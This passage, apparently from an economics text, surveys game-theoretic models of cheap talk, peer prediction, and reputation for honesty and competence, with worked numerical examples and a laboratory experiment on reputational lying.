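The original accept-or-refuse game has h = 1, which is the border between the cases. The sender's payoff is then state-independent: it depends only on what the receiver does. Three papers on such senders have conclusions that seem incompatible.

Margaria and Smolin obtain almost completely truthful reports by having the receiver keep track of the sender's total payoff. She can do this without knowing the states because his payoff depends only on her actions. They do not use quotas, because an impatient sender would use up his "good" reports early.

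Suppose the target is 0.4 a round. She acts on his reports for 100 rounds, then ignores them until his average is back at 0.4. If he had 47 acceptances, she refuses the next 17 or 18 proposals. If he had only 33, she accepts everything for about 12 rounds. If he called all 100 proposals good, she refuses the next 150. (These figures ignore discounting, which the paper's construction accounts for exactly.) His total is the same whatever he reports, so he gains nothing by lying. If he reports truthfully, the corrections take about eight rounds for every 100 rounds of reporting, or less than one per 100 if she waits 10,000 rounds before correcting.

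Margaria and Smolin illustrate the method with a planner who allocates a resource to one of two regions each period. Each region's need is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and its representative always wants the resource. The planner guarantees each region its long-run share and can then ask the representatives where the need is. This raises her average payoff from 0.5 to nearly 0.75.

Their general result is a folk theorem without feedback. Patient players can come arbitrarily close to any feasible payoffs that give the receiver at least what she could get by ignoring the sender. In the accept-or-refuse game, these payoffs form the same triangle that patient players can reach when every lie is discovered. So a very patient receiver need not lose anything by never learning the truth.

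However, the sender's incentive to be truthful is very weak. He is indifferent between all his messages, so the slightest preference for having bad proposals accepted would lead him to lie. Margaria and Smolin acknowledge that their construction fails once payoffs depend on the state even a little. A slight dislike of lying would instead lead him to tell the truth.

Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022), in *Goodwill in communication*, assume that the expert cannot see whether the decision maker follows his advice. They show that the ongoing relationship is then equivalent to a single exchange of cheap talk in which the expert can also destroy a limited amount of his own payoff. The relationship often helps, but it never gives the expert commitment power. Jain (2026), comparing this result with his own in *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback*, reports that the relationship brings no gain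 to an expert whose payoff does not depend on the state.

The running example shows why. The sender does not see the receiver's actions and cannot react to them, so she can choose the best action for her current belief in every round without affecting later rounds. Let V be the sender's highest average payoff per round in any equilibrium. As in the single exchange, he must sometimes send a message that she refuses, and every message he uses must give him the same payoff. His payoff therefore equals what he gets after the refused message, which is nothing in the current round and an average of at most V per round from the next round on. This gives V ≤ δV, which is possible only if V = 0.

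The argument does not apply to Margaria and Smolin's receiver. When a sender has had too few proposals accepted, she compensates him by accepting proposals she would rather refuse, and she does this because he would notice if she didn't.

Jain also assumes that the sender never sees the actions, yet the sender gets the full persuasion payoff of 0.8, the most he could earn by committing to a rule in advance. The receiver sets a quota of 80 "good" reports in 100 and accepts every proposal the sender calls good. The sender follows the two-thirds rule, and he has no reason to depart from it because she accepts 80 proposals whatever he does.

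The difference lies in how strictly each player must optimise. Kuvalekar and colleagues use an exact equilibrium, in which the receiver takes the best action after every history. Jain uses a uniform equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small margin by deviating, and the same strategies must meet this test for all sufficiently patient players. His receiver does not always take her best action, because when the sender runs out of "bad" reports, she accepts some proposals that he calls bad and that she knows to be bad. This happens in about 1.6 rounds in 100, so she could gain about 0.016 a round by refusing them. In blocks of 10,000 rounds, she could gain only 0.0016 a round. An exact equilibrium rules out even this small loss, and the quota fails without it.

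| Result | Does the sender see her actions? | How closely must players optimise? | Sender's highest payoff here | Is nearly full truth possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margaria and Smolin | Yes | Exactly | Close to 0.8 | Yes |
| Kuvalekar and colleagues | No | Exactly | 0 | No |
| Jain | No | Within a small margin | 0.8 | Yes |

The three results are therefore consistent. Whether Jain's result is good for a receiver depends on the quota she enforces. If she allows 40 "good" reports in 100, truthful reports are an equilibrium in his sense and each side gets 0.4. If she allows 80, half of the "good" reports are false and she gets nothing from them.

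Jain gives an example in which a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, each equally likely to be the good one. The think tank prefers reform 2 whichever is good. If it always recommends the good reform, its average payoff is 1.5 and the lawmaker's is 4. If it also recommends reform 2 in a third of the cases where reform 1 is good, it recommends reform 2 two thirds of the time overall. Its average payoff then rises to 5/3 and the lawmaker's falls to 10/3. The lawmaker still follows the advice because she would get only 3 by keeping the status quo.

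Approximate equilibrium may also be too generous an assumption, because a deviation that gains one player little can harm the other a lot. With the quota of 40 in 100 and δ = 0.999, a sender who says "good" in the first 40 rounds regardless of the facts gains only about 3 per cent, but the receiver goes from earning about 0.36 a round to losing about 0.08. The receiver's own small gain from deviating is also a problem, because once the sender expects her to judge each report on its merits, he again benefits from exaggerating. Jain's result therefore suits a receiver who applies a quota by habit or by rule, such as an office that fixes the number of grants in advance, better than one who reconsiders every case.

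### Comparing several informants

With a single sender, the receiver can compare the reports only with the odds. With several, she can also compare the reports with one another. Jackson and Sonnenschein use such comparisons when three or more people report, to stop groups from coordinating their lies. For the decisions on which one person claims a given preference, they check whether the others' claims have the frequencies that independent preferences would produce. If a group's claims fail the check, their rule replaces them with random ones.

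Comparing informants' reports can be more useful when they know something about the same fact. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which pays each informant according to how well her report predicts another informant's, so nobody needs to know the truth to set the payments.

Paying reviewers just for agreeing with each other would not make them truthful. Suppose one proposal in ten is good, and two reviewers, Ann and Bob, each receive a private sign of its quality that is right eight times in ten. If Ann sees a good sign, the chance that Bob saw one too is only 0.38, because good proposals are rare. If she were paid for agreeing with him, she would say "bad" despite her good sign.

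Peer prediction instead turns Ann's report into a forecast of the probability that Bob will say "good". The forecast is 0.38 if she says "good" and 0.22, the correct figure for someone who saw a bad sign, if she says "bad". The method then pays her by a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected payment when the forecast equals the true probability. One such rule pays 1 minus the squared error. If Bob is truthful and Ann saw a good sign, she expects about 0.763 for truthfully saying "good" and 0.735 for saying "bad".

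The margin of 0.028 is small, and the calculation assumes that Ann cares only about the payment. If acceptance were worth 1 to her and her report decided it, the payments would have to be about 35 times larger to keep her honest.

A more basic objection is that the reviewers can agree on an uninformative answer. In this example, if both always say "bad", each forecasts a 0.22 chance that the other will say "good". The other never does, so each earns about 0.95, compared with an average of 0.81 when both are truthful. Neither gains by being the only one to switch to "good".

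Drazen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) proposes a scoring method designed to make truthful answers score higher, without the designer needing to know how likely each answer is. Each respondent answers a question and estimates what share of people will give each answer. An answer's information score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric average of its predicted shares, so an answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

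The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Reviewers who saw a good sign expect 38 per cent of the others to have seen one, while those who saw a bad sign expect 22 per cent. A reviewer with a good sign therefore thinks the group as a whole will underestimate how many say "good". In a large, truthful group with the odds used here, she expects an information score of about 0.13 from saying "good" and −0.31 from saying "bad".

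If everyone instead tossed a coin and predicted an even split, every answer would have an information score of 0, and nobody could gain by answering differently. Truthful answers average about 0.06. Prelec proves more generally that no equilibrium has a higher expected information score than the truthful one. This gives respondents a reason to answer truthfully rather than toss coins, but coin-tossing is still an equilibrium. A group that swapped the words "good" and "bad" would score the same as a truthful one, which is the undetectable permutation again.

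In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013), Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh propose a method that uses reviews of many items. It rewards two reviewers for agreeing about the same item and subtracts a penalty based on how often they agree across different items. Reviewers who always say "bad" agree just as often across different items as on the same one, so they earn nothing. In the example, truthful reviewers agree 68 per cent of the time on the same proposal and about 61.5 per cent of the time across different ones, so they earn 0.065.

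Reviewers can still defeat this payment by coordinating on something irrelevant that both can see. For example, they might call a proposal good whenever its title begins with certain letters. If those letters begin 26 per cent of titles, the reviewers will say "good" exactly as often as truthful reviewers would, so a quota would not prevent this. They would agree on every proposal and earn about 0.38, nearly six times as much as for reporting truthfully, but their reports would contain no information about quality.

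## Reputation for good intentions

So far the receiver has known what the sender wants, and only the state has been hidden from her. Often she is also unsure about his motives. Some brokers want their clients to do well and others want to get rid of a share, and both kinds will say that it is cheap. A reputation for good intentions is the receiver's belief about the sender's motives, formed from his record. (She may also wonder whether he knows what he is talking about, but a reputation for ability works differently.)

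Suppose some senders in the accept-or-refuse game always report the truth, while the rest are opportunists who want every proposal accepted. Let λ be the receiver's probability that the sender is honest. Even if opportunists call everything good, a "good" report is true with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6(1 − λ)), which reaches one half when λ is one third. The receiver can therefore believe a stranger if at least one sender in three is honest.

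Now let λ be 0.4, and suppose she expects an opportunist to call half of his bad proposals good. An honest sender says "good" 40 per cent of the time and an opportunist 70 per cent. When she hears "good", Bayes' rule lowers her estimate that he is honest to

(0.4 × 0.4)/(0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.28.

If he calls the proposal good and it turns out to be good, her estimate goes back to 0.40, because both kinds of sender would have called it good. If it turns out to be bad, he lied, and her estimate falls to 0. If he calls the proposal bad instead, her estimate rises to 0.57.

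So he gains nothing by recommending good proposals, however many there are, and improves his reputation only by admitting when a proposal is bad. If she never learns how the proposal turned out, her estimate stays at 0.28.

### An enemy who tells the truth

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studies a receiver who must decide whether to trust a sender when she is unsure of his motives and can judge his reliability only by his conduct. The sender is either a friend, who shares her interests and tells the truth, or an enemy, whose interests are the opposite of hers.

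A simple example shows what an enemy might do. In each of nine rounds, the receiver has to answer a yes-or-no question, and only the sender knows the answer. The receiver wins the stake if she is right and loses it if she is wrong, and an enemy gains whatever she loses. She thinks the sender is a friend with probability 0.6. She learns the answer after each round, so a single lie exposes an enemy and ends his influence. The stake is 1 in each of the first eight rounds and 10 in the ninth.

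An enemy who lies in the first round gains 1 and nothing afterwards. If he tells the truth eight times and then lies, he loses 8 and gains 10, for a total of 2, so he waits until the ninth round to lie. Friends and enemies behave identically until then, so eight true reports leave the receiver's probability that he is a friend at 0.6. She still follows his advice in the ninth round because it is right with probability 0.6.

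If the last stake were 5, the enemy would lose more by waiting than he gained. He would therefore lie in the first round, and one true report would prove that the sender was a friend. How much a truthful record reveals about the sender thus depends on what he could have gained by lying at the time, compared with what he could gain by waiting. A record built on small claims is weak evidence about a large one, but it can still benefit the receiver, who in the first version wins 8 from true reports even if the sender is an enemy. Sobel's theory explains both how people become credible by being reliably useful and when it is in their interest to "cash in" on their credibility.

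### Honest mistakes as cover

The enemy in the example can lie only once because a friend is never wrong. Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque, in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992), gave the sender imperfect information, so that a false report might be an honest mistake.

Suppose the sender's information is right three times in four, and the receiver expects a friend to report what he believes and an enemy to report the opposite. A friend's reports are then wrong a quarter of the time and an enemy's three quarters of the time. Each wrong report divides the odds that the sender is a friend by three, and each right one multiplies them by three. If the receiver starts with a 0.95 probability that he is a friend, one wrong report lowers it to 0.86, a second to 0.68 and a third to 0.41. She has reason to follow his advice while the probability is above one half, so he can mislead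 her three times in a row before she stops listening. Lies are safer in fields where honest experts are often wrong. If the sender's information were instead right 99 times in 100, a single wrong report would lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.16.

An enemy can also repair his reputation, since a few true reports will offset a false one. Morris (2001) reports in *Political Correctness* that Bénabou and Laroque found the enemy sometimes tells the truth to invest in his reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it. In his own related example, Morris finds that an adviser with bad motives lies most of the time when his reputation is very high or very low, because one more report would hardly change it. The adviser invests in his reputation when the receiver is unsure about him.

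### Starting with small stakes

People often test a new partner with something small. This test fails in the nine-round example because the enemy passes it. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) shows that starting small can be useful for a different reason.

In their model, the sender is unsure of the receiver's preferences, but both know the sender's. For instance, a manufacturer who knows the state of demand recommends a price to a retailer whose aims may differ. The state is 0 or 1, and the sender wants an action equal to it. An unbiased receiver wants the same action, while a biased one wants an action higher by b. Each player's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the action that player wants.

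Suppose the bias b is 1. When the state is 1, a sender who expects a biased response prefers to report 0, because a biased receiver who believes that report will choose 1. He tells the truth only if the probability of a biased response is at most 1/(2b), which here is one half. If he thinks the receiver is biased with probability 0.7, a single exchange conveys no information.

Now suppose the sender can divide the total stakes between two rounds. In the best equilibrium for everyone, he puts one fifth in the first round and four fifths in the second. A biased receiver hides her bias in the first round with probability 3/7, so he faces a biased response with probability 0.4 and is willing to tell the truth. If he sees an unbiased response, the probability he assigns to her being biased falls from 0.7 to 0.5, just low enough for him to tell the truth again. A biased receiver then acts on her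 bias in the second round. Hiding it in the first round lowers her payoff by 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and the information she gets in the second raises it by 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2, so she is indifferent to hiding it.

The first round's share of the stakes is 1/(1 + 4b²), or about 6 per cent when b is 2. With more rounds, a larger possible bias makes the stakes start lower and grow faster. These results assume that the players settle on the equilibrium that is best for both, and that past play matters only through the receiver's reputation.

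Small early stakes help here because behaving well then means giving up little compared with the later gain. Atakan and colleagues find that the sender does not even want to expose a biased receiver at the start, because once he knew she was biased he could no longer communicate with her, and he too would lose from that.

### Why a good adviser may avoid a true statement

In all these cases a concern for reputation makes someone with bad motives behave better. Morris asks what it does to someone with good motives. One of his examples is a foreign policy analyst during the Cold War who favoured better relations with Cuba but did not want to seem soft on communism. The argument has five premises, given here with the accuracy that Morris uses in his numerical examples:

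1. The state is 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the adviser has a private signal of it that is right three times in four.
2. The receiver wants to choose a number as close as possible to the state, so she chooses the probability that she gives to state 1.
3. A good adviser wants exactly what she wants, while a biased one always wants a higher number. She doesn't know which kind she has, but she knows the direction of the possible bias.
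4. Talk is cheap, and she can neither pay for accuracy nor bind herself to a rule for using the advice.
5. After she acts, both learn the state but she never sees the signal. They then face a second, similar decision. The adviser cares about his reputation only because he wants her to listen to him then.

In the second round, advisers no longer need to protect their reputations, so a good adviser reports his signal and a biased one says "1" regardless of his signal. The receiver responds more strongly to "1" if she thinks the adviser is good, so both kinds want to enter the round with a good reputation.

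Suppose that a good adviser also reports truthfully in the first round. A biased adviser must then say "1" more often than a good one, because otherwise saying "1" would not harm his reputation and he would say it every time. When he cares equally about both decisions, he always says "1".

If the receiver starts with a probability of 0.5 that the adviser is good, she becomes certain of it when he says "0". If he says "1" and the state is 0, her estimate falls to 0.20. If he says "1" and the state is 1, it falls to 0.43. Even a correct "1" is evidence of bias, because in state 1 a biased adviser always says "1", while a good one says it only three times in four because his signal is sometimes wrong.

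A good adviser who has seen signal 1 now has a reason to say "0". The receiver chooses 0.58 if he tells the truth and 0.25 if he says "0". Given his signal, the lie raises the expected loss from the first decision by 0.222. It also improves his reputation, which lowers the expected loss from the second decision by 0.0186 if the two decisions are equally important. He will therefore tell the truth if they are equally important, but lie if the second matters to him more than about twelve times as much as the first.

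Once good advisers start to say "0" against their own signals, the receiver learns less from "0" and responds to it less. Saying it falsely then does less damage to the current decision, so good advisers become more willing to do it. "1" becomes more suspicious, so a biased adviser who says it influences the decision less and harms his reputation more. He starts to say "0" as well, and saying it no longer sets a good adviser apart. Morris proves that if the second decision is important enough, the first-round reports contain no information in any equilibrium. The receiver learns neither the state nor what kind of adviser she has, even though a good adviser wants only to inform her.

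In Morris's model, reputation affects the receiver in three ways. It may make a biased adviser less biased and help her find out which kind of adviser she has, both of which benefit her. It may also make a good adviser lie, which harms her. Any of the three effects can be the largest. If the first decision is at least as important as the second, a good adviser can tell the truth in both rounds, and the receiver gains from keeping track of reputations. Information disappears when the current decision matters little compared with later ones, so the loss does her little harm, at least in that round.

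A longer relationship does not reliably solve the problem. Morris gives an example with infinitely many rounds in which truthful reporting by good advisers is not an equilibrium, even when they are extremely patient. An adviser with a very low reputation who says "0" loses a little influence now but is listened to in every later round.

The conclusion depends on the premises. If the bad adviser is an enemy, as in Sobel's model, he wants 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 0. Telling the truth then makes an adviser look like a friend, so a good adviser can always report it. If the adviser's information is perfect, the receiver can treat any false report as proof of bias, and both kinds of adviser tell the truth if they care enough about the second decision. The same is true if the adviser can later prove what signal he saw. If the bias is equally likely to go in either direction, good advisers still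 tell the truth when there are two possible signals, but with more signals they would tend towards moderate statements. An adviser who dislikes lying for its own sake would also be more likely to keep telling the truth, because his dislike of falsely reporting "0" would not weaken as the receiver stopped listening.

The argument therefore applies to soft judgements on subjects where the suspected bias has an obvious direction. A journal editor may suspect a referee of favouring papers from the referee's own school. If the referee cares a lot about the editor's future decisions, he may recommend rejecting a good paper from that school, so the editor should not take that recommendation as strong evidence about the paper.

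### A reputation for keeping one's word

A sender may also have a reputation for doing what he says he will do, whatever that is. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, give the example of a firm that faces a new customer each round. A customer gains 2 from buying a high-quality product and loses 2 from buying a low-quality one. The firm earns 2 from selling low quality. It earns 1 from selling high quality when its costs are low, and loses 1 when they are high. Only the firm knows its current costs.

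Suppose costs are low in 60 per cent of rounds. The firm would like to promise high quality in those rounds, admit to low quality in the others, and have customers believe it in both cases. It would then earn 0.6 a round on average. A reputation for always supplying high quality may be worth only 0.2, because the firm would also have to supply it when costs are high.

Before each sale, the firm announces what quality it will supply. Later customers learn whether it kept its word in each earlier round, but not what it announced. With some probability the firm is honest, meaning it chooses its announcements freely but always supplies the quality it announced. Otherwise it is an opportunist and may do anything.

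Even a very patient honest firm can fail to make any sales. In one equilibrium, both kinds of firm always announce and supply low quality, and nobody buys. If a firm did announce high quality, the customer would take it for an opportunist about to cheat her and would still not buy. An honest firm that kept such a promise would bear the cost without making a sale, and it would not improve its reputation, since opportunists also keep their word in every round by promising and supplying low quality. No firm ever promises high quality, so nothing corrects the customers' suspicion.

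A little uncertainty about what the firm can do removes this equilibrium. Suppose that in 1 per cent of rounds the firm can supply only high quality, perhaps because an inspector is visiting, and in another 1 per cent only low quality, perhaps because a skilled worker is ill. An honest firm that can supply only high quality must announce high quality, so a customer who hears that announcement can no longer be sure that it comes from an opportunist.

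She might still refuse to buy, but only if she thinks the firm is more likely than not to break its promise. If she then learns that the firm kept it, her estimate of the probability that the firm is honest more than doubles. This cannot happen often, because a probability of 1 per cent can double only six times before it would pass 100. The full proof also covers cases where the announcement itself may arouse suspicion and where later customers do not know what the firm promised. The average number of rounds in which customers distrust an honest firm still has a limit that does not depend on the discount factor. For a patient firm, those rounds are therefore only a small initial loss. With the numbers used here, Fudenberg and colleagues' formula implies that either kind of firm, if patient enough, earns at least about 0.57 a round in every equilibrium.

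This result is much stronger than the folk theorem in the section on claims that the receiver can check afterwards, which showed only that good outcomes were possible. However, it concerns announcements of intended actions, and customers can later find out whether the firm did what it announced. Fudenberg and colleagues extend it to a firm that makes a product, observes its quality and reports it, provided that later customers learn whether the report was true. The guarantee then requires that any level of effort can lead to any quality. If quality follows exactly from effort, the equilibrium with a payoff of 0 returns. The proof needs a record of whether the sender kept its word, so it does not apply to a sender whose claims nobody can ever check.

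### Whether reputations last

The guarantee covers only the firm's average payoff, so an opportunist could earn it even if customers eventually found him out. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2004), Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson showed that customers will find him out under broad conditions. In their model, others get only noisy signals of a long-lived player's actions. He may be a committed type, who always plays the same way, or a normal type, who would not play that way if others knew his type. If he is normal, others become practically certain of it in the long run.

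An opportunistic seller cannot keep a reputation for honesty forever. If he behaved even slightly differently from an honest seller, his record would eventually show it. Suppose an honest seller makes innocent mistakes, so his descriptions match the goods 90 per cent of the time, while the opportunist's match 85 per cent of the time. A customer who starts out 95 per cent sure that the opportunist is honest would typically be only about 50 per cent sure after about 240 sales. To keep his reputation, the opportunist would eventually have to behave just like an honest seller. But customers would then expect honesty from both kinds of seller, and one bad outcome would hardly change their minds. He could lie with little damage to his reputation, so he would, and the difference in behaviour would return.

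The loss may take a very long time, and by then a patient seller may have earned most of what his reputation was worth. But the result still makes it harder to explain the honesty of old, established firms by their reputations, because it predicts that the effect of a reputation wears off.

One reply is that the sender's type can change. A firm gets new owners or a ministry gets a new minister, often without the public noticing what has changed. Mehmet Ekmekci, Olivier Gossner and Andrea Wilson, in *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations* (2012), showed that occasional hidden replacements can keep a reputation valuable after any history, because customers never become certain about the current owner. The same uncertainty lets trust recover. Suppose a new sender takes over with a 5 per cent chance each round, and half of all new senders are honest. After the receiver exposes a liar, the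 probability she assigns to the current sender being honest rises to one third in 22 rounds without further evidence. In the accept-or-refuse game, that is enough for her to start believing "good" again.

A second reply is that many real customers see only the last few sales, whereas the result of Cripps and colleagues relies on customers who can draw on the whole history. Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz, in *Limited Records and Reputation Bubbles* (2014), study buyers with such limited records. An opportunist can behave well until his bad conduct has dropped out of view, exploit his clean record and then repeat the cycle any number of times. His reputation recovers each time, but it does not keep him honest throughout. Deleting old reviews can let sellers do the same, though it may otherwise seem fair to those who have reformed.

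*Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) drops the assumption that some types are immune to temptation. The model has actions but no reports. When a buyer trusts him, a seller earns 1 by supplying low quality and 1 − θ by supplying high quality, where θ is a cost that only he knows. Because θ is always positive, every type of seller would gain by cheating the current buyer. Buyers see the outcomes of all earlier sales.

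In the equilibria that Pei constructs, even the seller with the lowest cost sometimes supplies low quality, so one betrayal does not expose a higher-cost seller. He can exploit his reputation and then rebuild it. Suppose buyers gain as much from high quality as they lose from low quality, and the lowest possible cost is 0.2. A patient seller whose cost is 0.6 can then earn up to about 0.62 a round, compared with 0.4 if buyers knew his cost. The cycle of betrayal and repair eventually ends because buyers learn something about his cost from each choice he makes. At some point they stop learning, and after that he gains nothing more from their uncertainty.

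## Reputation for being well informed

A receiver may trust a sender's motives and still doubt his competence. An economic forecaster, for example, may not care what his clients do with a forecast, but his next contract depends on whether they think he forecasts well. The report most likely to make him look accurate can differ from what his own evidence shows, so he may not tell them what he knows, even though they will eventually see what happened.

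### An expert whose evidence points the unlikely way

Suppose half of all experts are right 90 per cent of the time and half are right 50 per cent of the time. Nobody, including the expert himself, knows which kind he is. The state is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The expert gets a private signal that points to A or B, and he reports it. The receiver initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to his being one of the good experts, and revises it when she later learns the state. He cares only about making that probability as high as possible.

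If the receiver takes the sender's report as truthful, his reputation rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25) = 0.643 when the report matches the state and falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.25) = 0.167 when it doesn't.

Now suppose his signal says B. Signals are right 70 per cent of the time on average, so the probability of B is now

(0.1 × 0.7)/(0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.206.

He still thinks A is much more likely. If he reports B, his expected reputation is 0.206 × 0.643 + 0.794 × 0.167 = 0.265. If he reports A, it is 0.794 × 0.643 + 0.206 × 0.167 = 0.545, so he reports A.

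An expert who sees B should now put the probability that he is a good expert at 0.265. Good experts see B only 18 per cent of the time, while poor ones see it half the time, so seeing B is evidence that he is a poor one. Reporting A hides this evidence from the receiver.

A receiver who understands this learns nothing from "A", because the sender says it whatever he sees. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, show that when the prior favours one state this strongly, the only equilibrium outcome is babbling, where reports carry no information. The receiver's probability of B therefore stays at 10 per cent, whereas a truthful report of "B" would have raised it to 21 per cent and a truthful report of "A" would have lowered it to 5 per cent. A client who would buy insurance against B at any risk above 15 per cent therefore gets no warning when the sender sees evidence of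 B.

Experts report truthfully only if an expert who sees B thinks B at least as likely as A. If q is the prior probability of A, this requires 0.7(1 − q) ≥ 0.3q, so q can be at most 0.7, which is the experts' average accuracy. Experts therefore suppress contrary evidence when the receiver is already more confident than an average expert's signal alone could justify.

Below the limit, truthful reporting is possible but not guaranteed. At q = 0.6, Ottaviani and Sørensen's formulas give three equilibria: truth-telling, babbling, and one in which an expert who sees B reports B two-thirds of the time. A receiver who expects some false "A" reports cannot tell whether a wrong "A" came from a bad signal or a lie, so she lowers the expert's reputation less for it. This makes lying safer, so expecting the expert to lie can lead him to do so.

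All of this requires that she eventually learns something about the state. If she never did, she would have to judge him by the report alone. At q = 0.9, taking reports as truthful, she would give him a reputation of 0.62 for "A" and 0.265 for "B", and he would always say "A". Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999), in *Professional Advice*, conclude that an expert can't convey any information to an evaluator who gets no outside evidence about the state. (In the example, exactly even odds are an exception, because neither report then affects his reputation and he may as well be truthful.)

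### The general result

When there are only two possible signals, an expert can lie only by reporting the opposite of the truth, and a slight temptation may not be enough to make him do so, but a forecaster who reports a number can shade it a little. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when signals vary continuously and carry some information about ability, full truth-telling is impossible for almost any prior beliefs and any way of valuing reputation. Where truth-telling is an equilibrium, an arbitrarily small change in the prior beliefs and the way reputation is valued can destroy it.

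Suppose everyone expects growth of 2 per cent, and a forecaster receives a private signal of 4 per cent. If the signal and the common expectation are equally reliable, he now expects growth of 3 per cent. The receiver will judge him by how close his reported signal comes to the outcome, so if she believes his report, he does best to report a signal of 3. She might learn to correct for this by reading a report of 3 as a signal of 4, but he would then report 2.5 so that she inferred a signal of 3. No correction makes him reveal the exact signal, but he can credibly say whether it was above or below 2 per cent.

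The result resembles the coarse messages in Crawford and Sobel's model, but in that model the sender has a built-in bias in a known direction. Here the sender is tempted to misreport because the signal reveals something about the sender's ability. In the main examples, this shifts reports towards what people already expect, because an extreme forecast is more likely to look like the product of a poor signal.

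Ottaviani and Sørensen find two special cases in which the expert reports truthfully. In one, he either sees the exact answer or gets pure noise, so only his signal has any chance of being exactly right. In the other, nobody has any prior information about the state, so he has no conventional view to move towards.

If experts know how good they are, the two-state example always has an informative equilibrium. At q = 0.9, good experts report whatever they see, while a poor expert who sees B reports it only about 27 per cent of the time. Contradicting the common view is therefore a sign of skill. An expert's reputation is 0.87 after a correct "B", 0.51 after a correct "A", and 0.43 even after a wrong "B".

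Competition between experts does not necessarily make them more truthful. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that an expert who cares about how his ability compares with his rivals' behaves as he would without rivals, provided that the experts' errors are independent and his payoff depends on their actual abilities rather than on a ranking of their reputations. Paying experts for accuracy, for example through a proper scoring rule, could restore truthful reporting if the payments were large enough to outweigh their concern for reputation.

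An expert who can stay silent may hold back even more. In *Reputational Cheap Talk with Misunderstanding*, Guembel and Rossetto (2009) suppose that the receiver may misunderstand a message and that only the expert knows how likely this is. The receiver judges him by the average risk of misunderstanding among the messages that experts choose to send. If his message is riskier than average, she will too often blame him for errors that came from misunderstanding, so he does better to stay silent, which leaves his reputation unchanged. His silence lowers the average, so the expert with the next riskiest message drops out too. In the end, experts speak only when the risk is as low as it can be.

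### Conformity without a crowd

Economists use the word "herding" for two kinds of imitation. In Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992), people choose in sequence and see what earlier people chose. After a while, those choices outweigh anyone's private evidence, so each person sensibly copies them, even though nobody in the model cares about reputation. In David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), the second manager to choose imitates the first to protect his own reputation. Scharfstein and Stein attribute this mainly to able managers seeing the same evidence, which makes disagreement look like a sign of incompetence.

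Ottaviani and Sørensen show that a single expert conforms to the prior even without a predecessor or shared evidence. An earlier report matters only because it changes that prior. In the running example, suppose the probability of A starts at 0.6 and a first expert truthfully says "A". The probability rises to 0.78, above the limit of 0.7, so a second expert who sees B will also say "A".

Someone choosing for himself after the same two signals would also pick A, because the signals cancel and leave the probability of A at 0.6. But he would readily tell anyone who asked that his own evidence had pointed to B, while the expert with a reputation to protect would deny it. Asking people for their evidence as well as their choice therefore remedies herding among people choosing for themselves, but not herding driven by reputation.

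### Crystal balls in the laboratory

Outside a laboratory, researchers rarely know what private information an expert had, so they cannot tell a lie from a mistake. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, solved this problem with an experiment in which a computer picks one of two urns with equal probability and draws a ball from it. Each ball has a coloured shell, which is the signal, and a hidden core, which is the state. In the informative urn, every shell matches its core. In the uninformative urn, half the shells are blue and half are orange, whatever the colours of the cores.

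The reporter sees only the shell and reports a colour to an evaluator. The evaluator then sees the core and states how likely it is that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter earns one euro times that probability, and the evaluator earns more for accurate assessments. To keep the task simple, reporters can lie only by calling an orange shell blue, and they decide before each draw whether they will do so if the shell is orange.

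The experiment had 47 reporters and 47 evaluators, who played 64 rounds with changing partners. The core was blue with probability 0.6 in half the rounds and 0.8 in the other half. The shell matches the core 75 per cent of the time on average, so truthful reporting can be an equilibrium only when the probability of a blue core is no higher than 0.75. Truthful reporting and always saying "blue" are therefore both equilibria at 0.6, but always saying "blue" is the only equilibrium at 0.8.

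Among experienced players, 49 per cent of plans were truthful at 0.6 and 37 per cent at 0.8. The difference is in the predicted direction but much smaller than a switch from full truth to none. At 0.8, more than a third of plans were truthful even though a reporter who saw an orange shell could have raised his expected rating by about 10 percentage points by lying. At 0.6, about half the plans were dishonest even though telling the truth was better by about 2 points.

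The averages combine reporters who behaved differently. About 41 per cent mostly lied at both priors, 30 per cent were mostly truthful at both, and only 15 per cent switched as the theory predicts. A dislike of lying could explain the mostly truthful group. But in a 2019 revision of the paper, Meloso and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because reporters at a prior of 0.8 were no more willing to lie when the evaluator was a computer they could not harm. Trust did make a difference at the 0.6 prior, where 65 per cent of plans were truthful when the computer treated every report as true.

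Evaluators had more trouble than reporters. They reacted more to a wrong "blue" at 0.8, where lying was more common, when they should have reacted less. A wrong "blue" is strong evidence of a bad urn if reporters are truthful, but weaker evidence if they often lie.

| Prior of blue | Report of "blue" | Average rating (%) | Correct rating, given how often reporters lied (%) | Rating predicted if evaluators take accuracy for truthfulness (%) |
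|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Right | 54 | 57 | 60 |
| 0.6 | Wrong | 35 | 40 | 33 |
| 0.8 | Right | 56 | 55 | 62 |
| 0.8 | Wrong | 30 | 44 | 28 |

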